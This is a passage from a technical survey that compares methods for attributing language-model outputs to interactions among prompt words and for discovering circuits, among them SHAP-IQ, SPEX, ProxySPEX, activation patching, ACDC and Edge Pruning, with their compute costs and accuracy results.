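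Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from the regression instead. They add a coefficient for every interaction up to a chosen order, keep the KernelSHAP weights and constraints, and define the interactions as the coefficients that fit best. These coefficients add up to the difference between the outputs for the complete prompt and the fully masked one, which isn't true of the Shapley interaction index. With pairs included, the R² in the three-word example rises from −0.23 to 0.98. A close fit is unsurprising with seven coefficients for eight outputs, but the increase shows how much of the earlier error came from leaving out pairs. To estimate the coefficients, they solve the regression on a sample of masked inputs, so they have to list every interaction in advance.

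*SHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues, 2023) avoids the regression by rewriting the interaction index as a weighted sum of the model's outputs over all masked inputs. Each weight depends only on how many variables the input keeps and how many of those belong to the interaction. The method draws random masked inputs, runs the model once on each, and uses the weighted output to update the estimates for all interactions. It evaluates every very small and very large set of kept variables, since there are few of them. The estimates are correct on average, but their variance can be large.

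*SVARM-IQ* (Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reduces this variance by sorting the outputs into groups before averaging. For each interaction, it groups masked inputs by which members of the interaction they keep and how many other variables they keep. Outputs within a group tend to be similar, so a few samples are enough to estimate each group's average. On an image divided into 16 patches, 5,000 passes gave single-patch and pair scores that looked almost identical to the exact ones, which took 65,536 passes. The drawback is that the method must store many averages, about 127 million for all triples among 100 variables.

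The language-model tests of both methods used a small model, DistilBERT, and film reviews of only 14 tokens. Fumagalli and colleagues allowed up to 2¹⁴ passes, enough to run every masked input. One reason for using such short texts is that measuring an estimator's error requires the exact answer, which takes 2ⁿ passes for n tokens. The benchmark library *shapiq* (2024) stores the outputs for every masked input in its test problems with up to 16 variables, so researchers don't have to rerun the models. Fumagalli and colleagues went up to 30 variables only with a synthetic function built from 50 known interactions.

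Butler and colleagues say that SHAP-IQ doesn't scale beyond about 20 variables. They left it and SVARM-IQ out of their comparison on prompts with hundreds of variables because both methods enumerate all interactions. Enumeration is a serious obstacle at order 5 but much less of one for pairs, because 100 variables have only 4,950 pairs and updating an estimate for each after every pass takes little compute. For pairs, the limit of about 20 therefore has more to do with checking the estimates than with computing them.

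### Fitting decision trees first

*KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) extended KernelSHAP's regression to the Shapley interaction index. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as accurate but says it needs too many samples when there are many interactions to fit. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, runs the model on a sample of masked inputs and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, without running the model again. Variables interact in a tree only if they occur on the same path from root to leaf, so the method doesn't have to go through every combination.

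The result describes the trees, which may differ from the model. ProxySHAP can correct for this by applying SHAP-IQ-style sampling to the difference between the trees and the model, but the correction adds noise. Thies and colleagues show that the correction's variance can grow in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of passes. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 variables, or when the number of passes is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹. With 100 variables, nᵏ⁻¹ is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for order 5.

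Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than earlier methods at both small and large budgets. When ProxySHAP was applied to CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image, the correction didn't improve the results and made the calculation take about ten times as long. These tests used 60 to 72 variables and between 1,000 and 100,000 passes.

ProxySHAP also runs with more than 1,000 variables, but its accuracy on language models at that size is uncertain. For problems with at most 25 variables, Thies and colleagues obtained exact answers by running every masked input. For larger problems, they used models whose interactions are easy to calculate, many of which were decision trees. They acknowledge that this may favour ProxySHAP, which is also based on trees. They had no exact answers for CLIP, so they checked the explanations by adding and removing inputs in order of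 importance.

### A network that computes its own Shapley values

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) avoids sampling by changing the model. It uses a neural network designed so that each hidden unit represents one AND interaction among a fixed set of input variables. Variables outside the set must not affect the unit, and masking any variable in the set must reduce the unit's activation to zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the units.

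A unit's contribution to the output is then an interaction of exactly the variables in its set. Dividing each contribution equally among those variables and adding up each variable's shares gives the exact Shapley values. One forward pass produces the activations, and the remaining arithmetic is negligible. An earlier design, ShapNet, could guarantee exact values only for interactions of a few variables, usually up to four, and needed 2⁴ = 16 times the computation of an ordinary network. HarsanyiNet does not limit the size of interactions in this way.

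Existing language models don't meet the two requirements. Attention mixes information from many tokens, so a unit in a later layer can depend on almost all of the preceding text. Masking one word usually changes the unit's activation without reducing it to zero. Chen and colleagues built networks that meet the requirements only for tables and images, and trained them from scratch. A language model of this kind would need its own training run, and its Shapley values would explain the new model, not the one already in use.

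## Recovering a few strong interactions from thousands of masked inputs

Without assumptions about the model, exact extraction takes 2ⁿ passes. Far fewer are enough if nearly all interactions are close to zero and an algorithm can find the large ones. SPEX and ProxySPEX do this for prompts with hundreds of input variables, using about a thousand to several tens of thousands of passes.

### When to expect sparsity

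Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that a model has few strong interactions on an input if three conditions hold:

1. No interaction has more than M variables.
2. The output rises on average as more of the input becomes visible. Let ū(m) be the average output over all masked inputs that keep m variables, minus the output for the fully masked input. Then ū(m) must never fall as m increases.
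3. The output doesn't collapse too quickly when words go missing. For some constant p, ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m) whenever m′ is smaller than m.

The number of order-k interactions stronger than a threshold τ is then at most roughly

$$\frac{\bar u(1)}{\tau\,|\eta_k|}\;n^{\,p+\delta},$$

where δ is a correction that depends on the outputs, and η_k is the share of the order-k effects that remains after positive and negative ones cancel. The architecture of the network plays no part in the proof.

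The team tested the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 sentences and ten words from each. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, and p was mostly between 0.9 and 1.5. The models had 29 to 51 strong interactions per sentence on average, out of 1,024 possible, while the bound allowed 184 to 293. The team set M to 9, which excludes only the interaction of all ten words, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a much lower limit would hold.

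A limit on order seems reasonable for long prompts, since an answer rarely depends on 100 words all being present. Redundancy is a bigger problem. If a document states a figure in 20 places and any one is enough, the Harsanyi formula produces over a million interactions of equal size. Ren and colleagues list such OR relationships as exceptions to their theorem, along with tasks that depend on every variable, such as deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

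The rising average is harder to guarantee as prompts get longer. With 1,000 variables, the average must not fall at any of 1,000 steps, and a long prompt may contain passages that contradict the answer. Small dips may not matter much, because even the sentences that failed the condition had only 43 to 80 strong interactions on average.

The lower bound on the output is the most doubtful of the three conditions. Suppose an answer needs three particular passages. With half the prompt visible, all three are present about one time in eight, so p is about 3. For 1,000 variables, nᵖ rises from 1,000 at p = 1 to a billion at p = 3, although a smaller ū(1) offsets some of the increase. The bound also weakens when interactions cancel out, as many did in the model comparisons by Lou and colleagues.

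The theorem makes sparsity plausible for long prompts but doesn't guarantee it. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of sparsity for inputs of about 20 variables, which are still short enough for exact extraction. A few thousand of the roughly one million interactions reproduced the outputs of small BERT language models almost perfectly.

### Pooling interactions instead of listing them

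A LASSO regression might identify the 100 interactions that matter from 20,000 passes, but its data table would need a row for each pass and a column for each candidate interaction. Among 100 variables, there are 79 million candidates involving up to five variables, so the table would have 1.6 trillion entries. The search therefore has to avoid listing every candidate.

Robert Dorfman described a similar problem in 1943, how to find the few soldiers with syphilis. An army can test a mixture of blood samples from many soldiers, and one negative result clears them all. The sparse Möbius transform in *Learning to Understand* applies this idea to interactions. When some words stay visible throughout, each measured interaction is the sum of several true ones. This summing was a flaw in the ten-word studies, but the transform uses it to pool candidate interactions.

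The invented outputs for "never fails to impress" show how this works. If "impress" stays visible while "never" and "fails" vary, four runs give four sums, called bins:

| Words that define the bin | Sum | Nonzero interactions in the bin |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | impress (1) |
| never | −0.5 | never (−0.5) |
| fails | −1 | fails (−1) |
| never, fails | 3 | never + fails (2), all three words (1) |

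The algorithm has only the sum for each bin. To find out what is in each bin, it repeats the runs with "impress" masked. If a bin holds a single interaction, its sum drops to zero when the interaction includes "impress" and stays the same when it doesn't. The last bin changes from 3 to 2, so it must hold more than one interaction. A second set of runs keeps "fails" visible and varies the other two words. The interaction of all three words is now alone in a bin, with a value of 1. Subtracting this 1 from the earlier bin's sum of 3, a step known as peeling, leaves 2 for the interaction of "never" and "fails".

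The method saves no passes on a three-word input, but the number it needs grows slowly, in proportion to Kn for K nonzero interactions among n variables. If no interaction has more than t variables, pooled tests reduce this to K·t·log n. In simulations with 1,000 variables and 100 interactions, the algorithm recovered every interaction from roughly 100,000 passes.

The simulated interactions were at random positions, and all other interactions were exactly zero. In a language model, thousands of weak interactions fall into the same bins as the strong ones and act as noise. A sum that should either vanish or stay the same may then change by 40%, which doesn't identify any interaction. The ±1 weights make this worse because they magnify independent errors 16 times in a bin that combines 256 outputs.

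*Learning to Understand* includes a version of its algorithm for noisy data, but the guarantee assumes equal noise in every bin, so it doesn't account for this amplification. Kang and colleagues report in their later SPEX paper that the algorithm fails in practice for this reason.

### SPEX, step by step

SPEX replaces Harsanyi interactions with Fourier coefficients, which average the outputs instead of magnifying their errors. The Fourier coefficient of a set of words is the average output when an even number of them are visible, minus the average when an odd number are, divided by two. For "never" and "fails", these averages are 1 and −0.25, so the coefficient is 0.625. With this averaging, the typical error in a bin built from 256 outputs is one sixteenth of the error in a single output.

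*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one AND interaction of k words spreads over 2ᵏ Fourier coefficients. An interaction of five words becomes 32 coefficients, each with 1/32 of its magnitude. SPEX therefore works best when the strong interactions involve few words.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Set up b = 8 switches, each of which controls a random half of the variables. Flipping a switch masks the visible variables under its control and reveals the masked ones. The switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, which give 256 masked inputs.
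2. Run the model on these inputs and take the Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. The result is 256 bins, each of which is a sum of coefficients of the full function. The wiring of the switches determines which bin each coefficient falls into.
3. Choose a fixed selection of variables, flip them in all 256 inputs, and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the selection includes an odd number of its variables. Repeating this with other selections, called shifts, gives a sequence of plus and minus signs for each bin.
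4. If one coefficient dominates a bin, decode its sign sequence to find out which variables it involves, and estimate its size.
5. Do all this for C = 3 independent wirings. Subtract each decoded coefficient from its bin in every wiring, which may leave another coefficient dominant elsewhere, and repeat until nothing more can be decoded.

Step 5 is a form of message passing, because a coefficient found in one bin helps decode other bins. Once the coefficients are known, a simple formula converts them into Harsanyi interactions, Shapley values or other scores without running the model again.

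Flipping one variable at a time would identify any set, but would take n shifts. SPEX instead takes its shifts from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code, and needs only about t·log₂ n shifts for sets of up to t variables. With t = 5, the basic decoder is certain to succeed if the number of variables in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so a set of three variables can tolerate two wrong signs. To recover more sets, SPEX also retries with the least certain signs reversed.

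The total number of passes is about

$$C\cdot 2^b\cdot t\cdot \log_2 n .$$

With C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5, this is about 25,500 passes for 100 variables and 38,300 for 1,000. The actual counts are 31,488 and 43,008, because BCH codes come only in certain lengths and each wiring also needs one unshifted set of runs. Butler and colleagues give a round figure of 20,000 passes for 100 variables. On one H100, the 70-billion-parameter model takes about two and a half hours to run 31,488 passes and nearly three and a half hours to run 43,008.

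Ten times as many variables thus require only 37% more passes if the number of strong coefficients stays the same. With 200 strong coefficients and 256 bins, about 46% of the coefficients are alone in their bin in any one wiring, and peeling can recover many of the rest. With 1,000 strong coefficients and the same number of bins, only 2% are alone, so peeling can hardly start. The number of bins, 2ᵇ, must therefore grow in proportion to the number of strong coefficients, and doubling the bins doubles the passes. A prompt with ten times as many variables and ten times as many strong coefficients needs about 14 times as many passes.

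### How well SPEX predicts the model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with b = 8 on three datasets. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for two question-answering datasets, DROP and HotpotQA. DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, and each word of the paragraph was a variable. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and each sentence was a variable.

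The table gives the average R² on random masked inputs. The linear columns show the better of two methods that score words individually.

| Words in the text | Reviews, SPEX | Reviews, linear | DROP, SPEX | DROP, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 64–127 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
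| 512–1,023 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | not tested | not tested |

SPEX was more accurate than the linear methods at every length, but its advantage shrank on longer texts, to 0.04 on DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. It found an average of 118 coefficients in reviews of 64 to 127 words and 82 in reviews of more than 1,000 words. Longer reviews are unlikely to involve fewer combinations of words, so with b fixed, SPEX probably missed more of them.

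Listing every interaction worked about as well as SPEX where it was still feasible. On HotpotQA prompts with 16 to 31 sentences, a regression on all interactions of up to three sentences had an R² of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for SPEX. The main benefit of SPEX is therefore that it can handle inputs too long for such a regression. The team suggests that a refined version would solve the regression directly when both n and the maximum order are small.

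### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of interactions

ProxySPEX reduces the number of passes by also using the tendency of strong Fourier coefficients to form hierarchies. If the set of "never", "fails" and "impress" has a large coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too.

Butler and colleagues used the direct subset rate to measure how often the subsets of a large interaction are also large. They took the sets with the k largest coefficients, removed one variable at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller set was also among the k. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}. Then {1, 3} scores 1/2 because {3} is missing, the other three sets score 1, and the rate is the average, 7/8. In 20 examples from film reviews and image captions, the rate was consistently above 80%.

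This hierarchy is partly a property of the Fourier coefficients, so it is weaker evidence about the model than it seems. A single AND interaction of three words has equally large coefficients for all eight subsets of those words, so its direct subset rate is 100% even if no smaller combination has any effect in the Harsanyi sense. The examples also came from DistilBERT and CLIP, neither of which generates text. The algorithm can still use the hierarchy regardless of its source.

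ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Mask each variable at random with a probability of one half, run the model, and repeat for α·n·log₂ n masked inputs. The constant α sets the budget.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. These are a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working from the leaves to the root. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients goes to the sets without the split variable, and half their difference goes to the sets that include it.
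4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captions.
5. Refit these coefficients to the original outputs if cross-validation shows that this helps.

Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they grow one split at a time. A tree can find the combination of "never" and "fails" most easily if splitting on "never" already improves its predictions. The trees did poorly in a synthetic test without a hierarchy, where the output depended only on whether the number of visible variables in certain sets of five was odd or even. Language tasks other than parity puzzles probably seldom have this structure.

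The experiments used film reviews, HotpotQA questions, DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, and image-caption pairs with 60 to 85 words and image patches. DistilBERT again classified the reviews, and CLIP scored the captions. The paper's main text lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters for the two question-answering datasets, but its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX tests.

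On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many passes as SPEX to reach the same R². The overall speedup was smaller, about three times for DistilBERT and five times for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With a large language model, the passes would take up most of the running time, so the speedup should be closer to tenfold. Across the four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO. Zhang and colleagues, whose own studies rely on exact extraction, describe SPEX and ProxySPEX as a practical way to handle larger inputs.

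Butler and colleagues used values of α from 2 to 8. Extending their formula to 1,000 variables gives these budgets:

| Method | Passes for n = 100 | Passes for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SPEX, b = 4 | 1,968 | 2,688 |
| SPEX, b = 8 | 31,488 | 43,008 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 2 | 1,329 | 19,932 |
| ProxySPEX, α = 8 | 5,315 | 79,726 |

At a fixed b, the number of passes SPEX uses grows with log n, while the number ProxySPEX uses grows with n log n. Above about 500 variables, ProxySPEX with α = 8 therefore uses more passes than SPEX with b = 8. This comparison is unfair to ProxySPEX, because its budget allows the number of strong coefficients to grow in proportion to n. If b were increased to allow the same growth in SPEX, its number of passes would also grow with n log n, and from a higher starting point. The team chose the n log n budget as a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering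 sparse signals from few measurements, and has no proof that it is enough for language models.

### What R² on random masks can miss

Both papers test their explanations on new random masked inputs. This is a fair test of whether the algorithm has learned the function it sampled, but a weaker test of whether the explanation applies to the prompt the user wrote.

Nearly all random masks of a long prompt hide about half of it, leaving text unlike anything the model receives in normal use. An explanation can accurately predict the model's behaviour on such fragments and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one sentence from the complete prompt.

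Random masks also hide strong interactions among many words. All the words of a k-word AND interaction are visible in only one of every 2ᵏ masks. A five-word interaction therefore accounts for about an eighth as much of the variance in the outputs as a single word with an equally large effect, and a ten-word interaction for about 1/256 as much. The ProxySPEX tests used 1,000 masks per prompt, so all ten words would be visible together about once. Missing such an interaction would barely lower R², even if it determined the answer on the full prompt. A fact stated in 20 places is also hard to detect, because almost every random mask leaves at least one copy visible and the fact appears to have no effect.

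Other tests stay closer to the original prompt. In one, researchers use the explanation to select a few variables, mask them, and measure how much the output changes. On long inputs, masking the variables selected with SPEX changed the output more than masking those selected with linear methods. ProxySPEX also outperformed the linear methods on all four datasets it was tested on. HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences that contain the answer. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences.

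The most convincing check of SPEX's attributions is to rewrite the prompt as other natural text. On the modified trolley problem, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX attributed negative effects to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence should have made the correct answer easier to see. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises SPEX for testing on few datasets and for not offering ways to improve the model's reasoning. The trolley edits only partly answer this criticism, because they improved the answers by changing the prompt, not the model.

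### Successors in 2026

ProxySHAP, the tree-based method by Thies and colleagues, improves on how ProxySPEX extracts interactions from its trees. A tree of depth d can have up to 4ᵈ Fourier coefficients, or about a million at depth 10, so ProxySPEX has to discard most of them. ProxySHAP skips the Fourier step and computes each Shapley or Banzhaf interaction in time proportional to the size of the tree. Banzhaf interactions are averages in which every masked input counts equally. Careful tuning of the trees made ProxySHAP more accurate but didn't help ProxySPEX.

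Erginbas and colleagues return to Harsanyi interactions and choose each masked input based on earlier results. Their algorithm masks half the words in a prompt and compares the output with that for the full prompt. The difference is the sum of all interactions that involve any masked word. If the difference is zero, the algorithm can ignore those interactions, provided they don't cancel out. Otherwise it divides the words further. For s interactions of up to d variables each, among n variables in total, the number of passes grows with s·d·log(n/d), which the team proved is close to the minimum possible. With 100 interactions of up to five variables among 1,000, this expression is about 3,800, before any constant factor.

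But the fully adaptive version has to wait for earlier outputs before it can choose new inputs, whereas SPEX can run all its masked inputs in parallel. A second version works in fewer rounds but uses about d times as many passes. Both require the weak interactions to be exactly zero, or the algorithm can never rule anything out. The experiments reconstructed networks from digital circuits and metabolism, where this condition holds. To work on language models, the method would need to tolerate noise.

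### Attention heads as variables

These algorithms can also search for interactions among parts of a model, since they need only variables that a researcher can switch off and an output to measure. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. As the output, they measured the model's accuracy on US history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

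The experiment covered three groups of three adjacent layers, near the start, middle and end of the model, with 96 attention heads in each group. For each group, 5,000 random subsets of heads were switched off by setting their outputs to zero. Each subset was tested for accuracy on 120 questions, so each group took 600,000 forward passes. Testing one subset took about 1.7 seconds on an H100, and testing all 5,000 took about two and a half hours.

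The team then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced models on the other 111 questions. ProxySPEX kept more accuracy than LASSO, and more than the best of 5,000 random choices, at every number of heads tested. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the effects in deeper layers. Each test question counts for almost a percentage point of accuracy, so small differences may be due to chance.

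Studying groups of layers separately leaves out interactions between distant layers. Studying all 1,024 heads together, with α still about 8, would take about 82,000 subsets, or about 10 million passes and 39 hours.

If the aim is only to find the most important heads, a simpler method may be enough. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for a few heads with large individual effects, ignoring interactions. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, the search tested 300 subsets drawn from all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the five heads it found had about as much effect as switching off five that ProxySPEX chose from 96 heads after 500 tests. However, ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget in this comparison, and choosing five important heads makes little use of the interactions ProxySPEX is designed to find.

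## Finding circuits by intervening on model components

The ProxySPEX experiment on attention heads switched off random subsets of them and fitted their joint effects. Circuit researchers more often change one component at a time, and they usually replace its activation with one from a related prompt instead of setting it to zero. Many of their methods also test the edges between components, which far outnumber the components.

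### Activation patching

Activation patching compares a clean prompt that produces the behaviour under study with a corrupted prompt that differs just enough to remove it. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model should continue "When John and Mary went out, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". The corrupted prompt could be "When Alice and Bob went out, Charlie gave a drink to", which gives no reason to prefer "John" to "Mary".

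Testing one attention head takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the output, for instance the log of how many times more probable "John" is than "Mary".
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the head's activation with the stored one, and record the new output.

The effect of a component c is the difference between the two outputs:

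$$I(c)=\mathcal{L}\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid c\leftarrow c(x_{\text{corrupt}})\big)-\mathcal{L}(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here 𝓛 is the recorded output, and the arrow means that c is set to its value on the corrupted prompt. If the output falls from 4 to 1.5, the head's effect is −2.5, and "John" goes from being about 55 times as probable as "Mary" to about 4.5 times.

The runs in steps 1 and 2 produce the activations of all components at once, but step 3 needs a separate forward pass for each component. A sweep over M components and K prompt pairs therefore takes K(M + 2) passes.

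Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros, so they don't need a corrupted prompt. But zeros can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, much as heavy masking produces text unlike normal input. Good prompt pairs take work to write, since the two prompts usually need the same number of tokens. In *CircuitKIT*, a paper on a software library for circuit analysis, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call writing these pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

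### The choice of components sets the cost

Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, from about 2.6 million neurons at each of 1,024 token positions. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, so a researcher can also choose much coarser components. The times below are for one prompt pair at 0.3 seconds per pass on one H100.

| Components | Number of passes | Time |
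|---|---|---|
| Whole attention and MLP layers | 160 | 48 seconds |
| Attention heads | 5,120 | 26 minutes |
| Neurons | 2.6 million | 9 days |
| Attention heads at each position | 5.2 million | 18 days |
| Neurons at each position | 2.7 billion | about 25 years |

A patched run can reuse the clean run's results for earlier layers and earlier tokens. This saves about three-quarters of the work on average, but the last row would still take about six years. Averaging over 100 prompt pairs multiplies each running time by 100, so even the sweep over heads takes almost two days.

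The passes are independent, so a thousand chips can finish a sweep a thousand times faster. But a sweep only ranks the components and doesn't show which ones exchange information. It can also miss redundant components. If either of two heads can supply the name "John", patching one changes little because the other still works. OR relationships cause the same problem when researchers mask words one at a time.

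### ACDC tests every edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges, which researchers had previously done by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the complete graph and sort its components from the output back to the input.
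2. Take the first component and go through the edges that lead into it. For each edge, replace what it carries with the corrupted value and run the model.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the full model and those of the reduced one. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
4. If the change raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
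5. Repeat this for each earlier component that still has a path to the output.

The remaining edges are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less closely.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs but 32,923 edges. It has so many edges because each component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later component takes as input. Conmy and colleagues also give each head three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine where the head attends, and a value, which determines what it copies. A head in the tenth layer can receive information from the input embedding and 117 earlier components, so 3 × 118 = 354 edges lead into it. Across the model, 31,320 such edges lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output. The other 432 connect each head's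 query, key and value to its own result.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model, has about 10.5 times as many heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small but about 118 times as many edges.

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so it needs up to 32,923 tests on GPT-2 small. Each test runs the model on every prompt in the dataset. With the 50 IOI prompts that Conmy and colleagues used, this takes up to 1.6 million forward passes. One of their runs took only eight minutes on an A100 because it didn't separate queries, keys and values. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

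A 70-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's layout has about 40 million edges. Testing them all on one pair of 1,024-token prompts would take over four months on one H100. Adding chips would speed this up less than it would a simple sweep, because each decision to remove an edge changes the graph for the next test.

ACDC gave encouraging results on small models. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small has to complete a phrase such as "from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. On IOI, one run recovered nine of the 26 heads in the manually found circuit and no others, but it missed the heads that make the correct answer less likely. A lower threshold recovered some of these, but the circuit then had 443 edges and included heads that the manual study hadn't reported.

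To save time, Conmy and colleagues mostly treated a head as one component across all token positions. In a Python documentation completion task, one head has two functions at different positions, and the resulting circuit could not represent them separately.

### What replaced ACDC

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) speeds up each test in ACDC by reducing numerical precision. Rounding all of the model's numbers to 8 bits ruined the search, because the effect of one edge can be smaller than the smallest difference that 8-bit numbers can represent. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the attention head under test at 32 bits and ran the other heads at 8. On GPT-2, the running time fell from 99 to 21 minutes and memory from 6.2 to 4.2 GB, with little loss of accuracy. But the number of tests stayed the same, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't make the search feasible for the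 largest models.

Most researchers have instead moved to methods that don't test edges one by one. Seth and colleagues timed six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. ACDC took 3,322 seconds, including evaluation, and the others took 25 to 140 seconds. The library's recommended default is EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all edges at once.

Studies disagree on whether ACDC or EAP-IG finds better circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept only 2% to 15%. In the test by Seth and colleagues, however, EAP-IG did far better than ACDC. Much of the disagreement may come from how the two studies matched circuit sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the sizes of ACDC's circuits,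 whereas Seth and colleagues converted ACDC's edges into a fixed number of components, which they say accounts for its poor score.

### Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. Every edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, which works like a dimmer switch. Component i then receives

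$$\sum_{j}\big[z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j\big],$$

where y_j is the output of an earlier component j during the run on the clean prompt, and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 corrupts it completely.

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at once while the model's parameters stay fixed. The training objective combines the KL divergence from the full model with a penalty for keeping too many edges. During training, the method adds random noise to the masks, stretches their range slightly beyond 0 and 1, and clips the values back to that interval, so that many settle at exactly 0 or 1. It then uses a threshold to round the rest.

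For GPT-2 small, training takes 3,000 steps with 32 examples each, or 96,000 examples. Each example needs roughly four passes: two through the full model (one for each prompt), one through the masked model on the clean prompt, and one backward pass. The total is about 384,000 passes, compared with up to 6.6 million for ACDC on 200 examples. The table compares the methods on IOI, with circuits that keep about 3.4% of the edges. Lower KL divergence is better. EAP is a simpler version of EAP-IG.

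| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL | Time, 100,000 examples | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

Edge Pruning takes about as long with 100,000 examples as with 200 because the number of training steps is the same. At ACDC's rate, 100,000 examples would take almost four months. EAP is by far the fastest on a small dataset, but its circuit reproduces the model poorly. Choosing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of 0.69, and ACDC's circuit also did worse than that.

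The main drawback of Edge Pruning is its memory use. An ordinary transformer can add all outputs into one residual stream, but Edge Pruning gives each component its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store every output separately. Mixing the outputs also adds about two operations per edge for each token and each unit of the model's width. For CodeLlama-13B, the mixing alone takes about 1.5 times as many operations as an ordinary forward pass.

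The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tested was CodeLlama-13B. They searched it for circuits that evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True", once with instructions in the prompt and once with worked examples. Finding each circuit took about 35 hours on 32 H100s, or about 1,120 H100-hours, and used 600 GB of CPU memory, although the prompts had at most 72 tokens. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder on Gemma 2 2B takes less than a fifth as many H100-hours, and the transcoder can be reused for many prompts.

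The circuit for prompts with instructions kept 1,041 of 3.87 million edges and answered 79% of the questions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. The circuit for prompts with worked examples had 1,464 edges and answered 87% correctly, compared with 89% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, far more than expected by chance, which suggests that the model uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The team still found circuits of this size hard to interpret and could propose a role for only a small part of one.

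### Masks on components instead of edges

Learning masks takes much less computation when they apply to components rather than edges. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained masks for layers, attention heads and individual neurons in a single run. The masks for GPT-2 small had 55,465 trainable values, whereas up to 1.5 billion edges could connect that many units.

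They compared their method with Edge Pruning and with DiscoGP, another 2025 method, which learns masks for both edges and individual model parameters:

| Method | Time | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Node pruning | 6 minutes | 6.3 GB |
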